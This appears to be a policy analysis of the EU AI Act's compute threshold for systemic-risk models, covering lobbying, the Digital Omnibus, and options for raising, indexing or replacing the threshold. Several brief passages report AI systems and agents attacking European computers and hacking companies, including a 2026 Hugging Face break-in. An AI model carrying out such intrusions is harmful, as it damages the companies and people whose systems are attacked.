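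The paper was France's contribution to a planned package to simplify EU rules. In it, France also called for a "legislative pause", during which the EU would stop passing new laws and help companies apply existing ones. This is compatible with the request to raise the threshold, because the Commission could do that without reopening the Act. But France also wanted to extend the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant technology companies may compete, to the whole AI supply chain, so that European firms could compete with large foreign companies on equal terms.

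By July, Germany was also pressing for a change. Both governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In December 2023, they had likewise worried about the effect of heavy rules on Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

France may plausibly have been acting for Mistral, the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold, since no other EU company was known to stand to gain immediately. This is an inference, because Bertuzzi and Comte mention Mistral only when they explain why the French economy ministry disagreed with the culture ministry about copyright. Germany's interest is harder to explain this way because no German developer was on the list. German companies would have gained mainly room to grow, or the freedom to make large modifications to models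 that a higher threshold removed from the systemic-risk class.

### Experts and industry

Some people who favour strict regulation of advanced AI also supported a revision. Bertuzzi names Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, among experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a provider contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, so these experts presumably wanted a broader or easier-to-use procedure.

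Combining the two measures makes sense. If a provider can easily show that its model is well behind the leaders, the Commission can set the threshold fairly low and rely on providers to challenge mistakes. Without such a procedure, it has to choose between a low threshold that covers many harmless models and a high one that misses some dangerous ones.

Bengio supported a revision, but CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, also lists him among the signatories of an open letter that urges the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over systemic-risk models. Supporting a revision therefore does not mean that he wanted weaker duties for the most advanced models. An expert may want fewer models classed as systemic-risk so that a small AI Office can concentrate on the most important ones, whereas the French and German governments reportedly wanted to reduce costs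 for companies.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the industry paper in the German lobby register, asked for a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025. It argued that the existing threshold would cover "less capable models than the regulation originally intended". This argument has some merit, because far more models were above the threshold by mid-2025 than when negotiators chose it, and Epoch AI put almost all of them below 10^26 FLOP.

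Raising the threshold tenfold would worsen a problem the paper itself points out, because more models that perform well with relatively little compute would fall below the threshold. The optional capability tests the paper proposes would not help much, since a company with a strong model below the threshold would have little reason to choose them.

On the day the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold" (quoted in Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Google alone had more models on Epoch AI's list than all EU developers together, so a higher threshold would not have mainly benefited the local firms that France and Germany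 wanted to help.

A higher threshold would not have satisfied other critics. CERRE's objection to classifying models by compute applies equally to a threshold of 10^26.

### Why the Digital Omnibus left the threshold alone

CCIA's complaint was about a choice the Commission had signalled four months earlier. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, because it could change the threshold itself by delegated act. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September about updating the threshold, at a meeting of the AI Board, through which member states advise on the Act.

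The main measures of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, do not include a change to the threshold. The Commission described its amendments as technical and wrote that they would not affect which AI systems the Act regulates. A higher threshold would have been hard to describe as technical, because it would have released some developers from the Act's heaviest duties for models.

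The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments that 21 member states made in February 2026, during the negotiations. Seven of them opened with general comments, none of which mentions the compute threshold. Denmark wrote that the main aim should be to extend deadlines for high-risk systems. Finland opposed additions that might delay the law, such as new prohibited practices, while Ireland and Slovenia supported a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Germany called its views preliminary and referred to a position paper of 23 October 2025 and written comments of 16 January.

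These opening comments suggest that the threshold was not among the governments' main concerns in the negotiations. They do not show that France and Germany had changed their minds, because a government that expected a delegated act had no need to push for an amendment.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It amends no article between Article 50 and Article 56, so Article 51 is unchanged. Its only change to the articles of Chapter V concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

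Parliament and the Council went beyond the Commission's proposal on other matters, for example by adding the ban on sexual images despite Finland's concern about delay. In 2026 they also restated Article 97, which lists the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts, and kept the power to amend the threshold on the list, leaving that decision with the Commission.

### Opposition to weakening the Act

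Civil society groups opposed the whole simplification campaign. In *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025), from the digital rights network EDRi, 52 experts, academics and organisations rejected any attempt to delay or reopen the Act. Armangau also quotes the head of the consumer organisation BEUC, who told reporters after the Commission published its proposal that it could only be read as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". In Amnesty International's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act*, sent shortly before the final negotiations, experts and organisations objected that the Commission had gone far beyond the technical changes it was supposed to make and had not followed basic democratic procedures.

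These signatories objected to delaying the Act, reopening it or rushing changes through, but they do not all necessarily oppose a higher threshold. A delegated act, which Article 51(3) has provided for from the start, could raise the threshold without opening the Act's articles to other amendments. Some signatories would probably still object, because a higher threshold would release companies from their duties, but others might agree with Bengio.

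The clearest case for lowering the threshold is still Hacker's 2023 argument for 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still adopt that figure by delegated act, but it would cover many more developers now than it would have in 2023.

More recently, campaigners have concentrated on enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a letter to EU leaders from three AI safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026, as new models gained dangerous cyberattack abilities and capable systems attacked European computers. They want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

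They also want the EU to be able to check the compute figures that providers report. This matters for the dispute over the threshold because, if it were 10^26 FLOP, providers of models just above that level would have the same incentive to underestimate their compute that providers near 10^25 have today.

### Where the matter stands

In February 2026, the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the rules that supplement the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, among other items. But the headline of LexisNexis' summary of the same list, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), appears to include a "compute-threshold review" among the priorities.

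The two accounts are compatible. Article 97 lists the power to amend the threshold separately from the power in Article 52(4) to update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission seems to have postponed work on the criteria but kept a review of the threshold on its agenda, though that review may not lead to a change. LexisNexis adds that it was uncertain whether the Commission had ruled out adopting the lower-priority measures in 2026.

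The top item on the list was a set of procedural rules for enforcing Chapter V, which the Commission has since adopted. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. He saw the issue as an early test of whether the EU could keep the Act up to date without making it unpredictable for companies. In July 2025 he had written of the Commission's "plan to update" the threshold, so apparently either the Commission had become more cautious or the plan had been less firm than it sounded.

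The AI Board met again on 18 November 2026. Uuk's summary lists a review of technological developments, AI for small companies, tests of autonomous vehicles and several other topics, but does not mention revising the threshold. The next meeting should take place in early March 2027.

The Commission's reasons for waiting are unclear. It may have wanted experience with enforcement first, and its guidelines already let providers of weaker models contest their classification. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 probably also made it harder to justify exempting any large model from the heavier duties. The Commission could still defend an increase if the models involved in such incidents stayed well above the new threshold, but it would have to explain that distinction to a public that had just read about AI agents hacking other companies.

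Companies have a reason to keep pressing for a higher threshold, because the providers of almost every model on Epoch AI's list have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a higher threshold applied before that date, some of these providers might never have to meet the systemic-risk duties for their older models. The Commission would have to send a delegated act to Parliament and the Council by 2 May 2027 for the ordinary objection period to end in time, or by 2 February 2027 if either of them extended the period.

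## What raising, indexing or replacing the threshold would change

The Act gives the 10^25 threshold two aims that would require moving it in opposite directions. If the systemic-risk class should contain only the most advanced models, as Article 3(64) suggests, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. But if the class should contain every model above a fixed level of dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as developers learn to reach that level with less compute.

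The table compares the main options, using Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above the threshold and the largest training run known since.

| Option | Who would leave the class | Who would enter it | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | Only providers that win a challenge | About two models a month | Fixed number, more disputes over exceptions |
| Raise to 10^26 | 31 of the 33 models, including both of Mistral's | Nobody | Good after a single change |
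| Index upwards, fourfold a year from December 2023 | Every known model | Nobody | Predictable number, unpredictable coverage |
| Index downwards, sixfold a year from December 2023 | Nobody | Nearly all new general-purpose models | Poor for small developers |
| Set at a fifth of the largest training run | Almost the same models as at 10^26 | Nobody | Poor, as it depends on a competitor's secret |
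| Add benchmarks as a second way in | Nobody | Efficient models below 10^25 | Poor before training |
| Add user numbers as a second way in | Nobody | Popular models below 10^25 | Fair, as providers can watch the count |
| Regulate by company | Small developers of large models | Small models from large companies | Good, if based on annual accounts |

### Two trends in opposite directions

An indexed threshold would follow a formula:

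T(t) = T0 · g^t

An index could multiply the threshold by a fixed factor each year. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the threshold had started at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when the negotiators agreed on that figure, and had risen fourfold each year, it would have reached 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP after three years.

To hold capability fixed, g has to be less than 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency, meaning the capability developers get from a given amount of compute, improves about sixfold a year. A developer would then need only a sixth as much compute each year for the same result. With g = 1/6, the threshold would fall over the same three years to 10^25 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 14,000 times lower than the threshold under the other index.

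Neither figure would work as law today. The higher one exceeds the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known training run, so no known model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The lower one is below the 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models, so the heavier duties would apply to almost every new general-purpose model, including those from small start-ups.

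Both rates are also uncertain. The largest known run grew from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 to 5 × 10^26 in July 2025, or 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI knew of no larger run as of September 2026, which lowers the average since December 2023 to about 2.3-fold a year. That figure is probably too low, because developers disclose less than they used to, but it describes the recent past better than fourfold does.

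Spending has grown faster. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. These figures do not measure the growth of training runs, because the budgets also pay for experiments and for running models for customers.

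Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives a doubling time for efficiency of 16 months, or about 1.7-fold growth a year, which is much slower than the rate Ho and colleagues give.

| Aim and yearly rate | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier only, compute grows 4-fold | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Frontier only, compute grows 2.3-fold | 2.3 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
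| Fixed capability, efficiency grows 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Fixed capability, efficiency grows 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The lowest figure in the table is probably too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A rate of algorithmic progress measured on large models therefore overstates the savings on small ones, and the overstatement grows as the indexed threshold falls.

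### Keeping 10^25 or raising it to 10^26

If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, more and more providers will have reason to contest their classification. A company can tell from the fixed threshold whether it must notify the Commission, but not whether its model will stay in the systemic-risk class. The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in its guidelines how far behind the leading models a model must be to leave the class.

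Mistakes above the threshold are easier to correct than mistakes below it, because a provider whose model is wrongly included in the class can object, whereas the Commission itself has to find a dangerous model below the threshold. This would favour a fairly low threshold if leaving the class were quick and cheap, but at present it is neither.

On Epoch AI's estimates, raising the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025 would have left one model each from xAI and Anthropic in the class, and none from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. Larger models have come out since, but perhaps fewer than outsiders assumed.

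Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. According to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less".

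With a threshold of 10^26, the Act would therefore not presume that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had high-impact capabilities, even though some were among the most capable in the world. To classify those models as posing systemic risk, the Commission would have to designate them one by one. A few might still exceed 10^26, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data and Anthropic's figure may not include it.

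Supporters of 10^26 could reply that the very largest models would stay in the class. In a comment under the post by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP, while several versions of Opus, the next size down, took less. If so, the higher threshold would separate the company's best models from the rest, but probably not for long. In Nesov's example, the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. A new model of the same ability would then need 10^26 FLOP, which is not "greater than" the threshold.

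Kaplan's statement also raises a concern about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a frontier model of 2026 took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and efficiency improved sixfold a year, another developer could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months, in early 2028. At the slower rate of one doubling every 16 months, this would take more than four years. The existing threshold probably still covers nearly all frontier models, but on the faster estimate, equally capable models could soon fall below it.

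### Thresholds that move by themselves

An index would let companies look up the threshold for any future date, but the law would have to say whether the date that applies to a model is the start of training, the end of training or the release. The choice matters because a threshold that quadrupled every year would rise by 12% a month and by 59% over a four-month training run, about twice the 30% error that the guidelines allow in a provider's estimate. The law would also have to say whether older models leave the systemic-risk category once the threshold passes them. If they did, GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would have left about six months after the deal on the Act.

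A small difference in the rate at which the threshold rises can decide which companies have the heavier duties. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25, came out in the same week of July 2024. A threshold that rose fourfold a year would have reached 2.4 × 10^25 by then, and only Meta's model would have been in the systemic-risk class. At 2.3-fold a year, it would have reached 1.7 × 10^25, and both models would have been in the class. Governments that wanted to help European developers such as Mistral would have had reason to argue for the higher rate, and nobody could have shown at the time that it was wrong.

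Tying the threshold to the largest current model avoids having to forecast how fast training compute will grow. At the end of 2023, the threshold was about a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A fifth of Grok 4's compute is 10^26, the figure that industry has requested. This is the best numerical argument for that figure, because adopting it would restore the ratio that the negotiators accepted.

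A relative threshold, however, works only if developers are about equally efficient. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they are not, since the company trained frontier models with less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Such a threshold would exempt the most efficient developers, though their models may be just as dangerous.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run would also make each company's duties depend on what its competitors train. If one developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP next spring, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and probably release everyone else, even though their models would be no safer. The Commission would need a reliable figure for the largest run, which the developer might regard as a trade secret. An annual announcement would give companies some notice, but they plan large training runs further ahead than that.

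California has chosen scheduled reviews instead. Its frontier AI law, summarised in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The legislature then decides whether to change the definition.

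The Commission could commit to reviewing the threshold on a fixed date each year without any change to the Act. Companies would know when the threshold might change, and it would stay the same between reviews. This would probably reduce legal certainty less than any other way of keeping the threshold current.

### Compute as a first filter

Whether the threshold is worth updating depends on how well compute still indicates capability and risk. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed using compute thresholds to identify potentially dangerous models for regulators and to make developers invest in understanding them. They thought a regulator could impose precautions based on compute alone, but that the developer should be able to drop them if they proved unnecessary.

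The EU scheme only partly follows this advice. Crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers a duty to notify the Commission, which serves as a filter, but it also triggers every duty in Article 55. Lawmakers could separate the two, so that a provider notifies the Commission at 10^25 FLOP and takes on the heavier duties only above a higher figure or after an assessment of the model. Companies such as Mistral would then have to send a notice and evidence but might avoid the heavier duties. The Commission would still be notified of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which would not happen if it simply raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Separating the duties would require an amendment to the Act, because Article 55 applies to all general-purpose models with systemic risk.

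Some of Heim and Koessler's 2024 defence of compute thresholds is now less convincing. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, but a sixfold algorithmic gain each year is hard to call gradual when the Commission has left its threshold unchanged for three years. They also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14%. They acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but saw no scaling laws that would justify counting it.

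Newer figures support the Act's cumulative count of training compute over a count of pre-training alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. Most of the improvement must have come from later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning, which only the cumulative count includes.

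Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, considers the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP arbitrary and argues that training compute is an inadequate measure for agents whose ability comes from reasoning at length during use. He also rejects a threshold for compute during use, because researchers know less about how it affects performance. It is also unclear which compute to add up, since several people may run the same agent at once without knowing of each other, and one run can store its results for another. An agent that keeps learning also blurs the line between training and use.

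Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take without human involvement. If experience has shown that sequences of up to 999 actions carry very little risk, a developer could allow 1,000. This limit would cover agents built on small models, which no training threshold does. It has serious problems as a legal test, because one action may be a keystroke or a bank transfer, and an attacker already inside a computer system needs few steps to do damage. It also regulates the finished agent, so it could not determine what a model developer must do before release. Osogami concedes that nobody yet has a better way than training compute to evaluate models for the most extreme risks.

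Compute is therefore still defensible as a first filter, though the case for it is weaker. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is very unlikely to match one trained with 10^26, and a developer can still estimate a model's compute before training starts. But compute is no longer much of a guide to which model is more capable when the models are within a factor of ten of each other, and the dispute over whether to set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 concerns a range of that size.

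### Benchmarks, loss and user numbers

The studies by Hobbhahn and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre offer two supplements to compute, a combined benchmark score and a count of users. The effect of these supplements depends on how the Commission combines them with the compute threshold. If a model had to meet both the compute and benchmark thresholds, the class of systemic-risk models would shrink, because it would exclude outdated models above 10^25 FLOP. The class would grow if meeting either threshold were enough.

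Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B is a likely candidate to enter under the second rule, since Epoch AI's method mistakenly placed it above 10^25 FLOP based on its test results. A capability test is meant to find models like this, which perform better than their compute suggests. Distilled models would enter for the same reason.

Replacing the compute threshold with benchmarks would make classification much less certain, because a developer would learn its model's class late in training, when it should already have assessed the risks and secured its servers. Heim and Koessler therefore exclude capability tests from the first filter and would use them at a later stage. Using benchmarks in the rebuttal procedure would reduce certainty less, since compute would still give the early warning and a low score would only release a provider from the systemic-risk obligations.

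The two leading American developers have recently discussed pre-training loss as a measure available earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Sonnet models show one drawback, and the report by Radar Digital gives another example of it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and the test settings varied, so the exact gaps mean little, but the two models' order was reversed between the two measures.

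Loss would probably be a worse legal threshold than cumulative compute. A regulator would have to prescribe a common set of texts for measuring it and keep them secret, because developers could otherwise train on them. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

Another alternative is effective compute, which multiplies the operations a developer used by the efficiency of its methods. This would measure capability better than raw compute if someone knew the right multiplier, but developers keep their best methods secret. Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold a year would give a multiplier of 216 for the three years from December 2023, so a new model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as about 10^27. The Reason Foundation's estimate would give a multiplier of about 5 for the same period, and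 few companies could accept a fine that depended on which estimate was used.

A threshold based on user numbers would address a different risk. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. If lawmakers applied the same test to models, those behind popular chatbots would enter the systemic-risk class whatever their training compute. If user numbers replaced compute altogether, a frontier model available to only a few customers would leave the class, although it might be the most dangerous model.

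A company can watch its user numbers rise and prepare, so a reach test is fairly predictable once officials have settled whom to count. But it comes too late to require a risk assessment before release. Like every other test here, it also applies to one model at a time, so none of these tests can detect a risk that Hacker and colleagues describe, in which many institutions rely on different models trained on similar data and all of them fail in the same way at once.

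### Regulating by company

Lawmakers could also attach the heavier duties to companies instead of models, which would remove many of the disputes about counting compute. A company would have the same duties whether it distilled a small model from a private one, merged several models or spent most of its budget on experiments. Kaplan's figures strengthen the argument. By You's estimate, Anthropic's yearly spending on compute has grown about ninetyfold since 2023, yet most of its new models took less than 10^26 FLOP. The company's budget is now a better indicator of its place at the frontier than the compute used for most of its models.

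California uses a company test, but only to narrow its compute test. According to the California Department of Technology, a "large frontier developer" must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company whose models all stay below 10^26 is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If efficiency keeps improving, California's law could therefore fail to cover a leading developer that the revenue test alone would have covered.

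A pure company test would bring in the small models of Google, OpenAI and similar firms, many of which pose little risk. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring a single risk assessment for the company's whole range, with detailed tests only for its strongest models. Smaller developers with models above 10^25 FLOP would leave the class, possibly including Mistral and China's Zhipu, depending on where lawmakers set the company threshold. Any little-known company that built something dangerous on top of an open model would also fall outside the class.

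A threshold based on a company's annual revenue or spending would give more legal certainty than most alternatives, because a company knows last year's figures before it plans this year's training runs. But a fixed sum goes out of date just as a fixed number of operations does. A threshold of $1 billion a year in compute spending would not have covered Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic now spends that much in less than ten days.

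A threshold based on spending would also need regular review, because many more companies would soon exceed it if spending grew three- or fourfold a year.

The Commission cannot introduce a company test by delegated act, because Article 51 classifies models and Article 55 attaches the duties to their providers. If lawmakers amended those articles, they would do better to add a company test to the compute threshold than to replace the threshold with one. A large developer would then have the heavier duties even for a frontier model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a smaller company would still have to notify the Commission when it trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.
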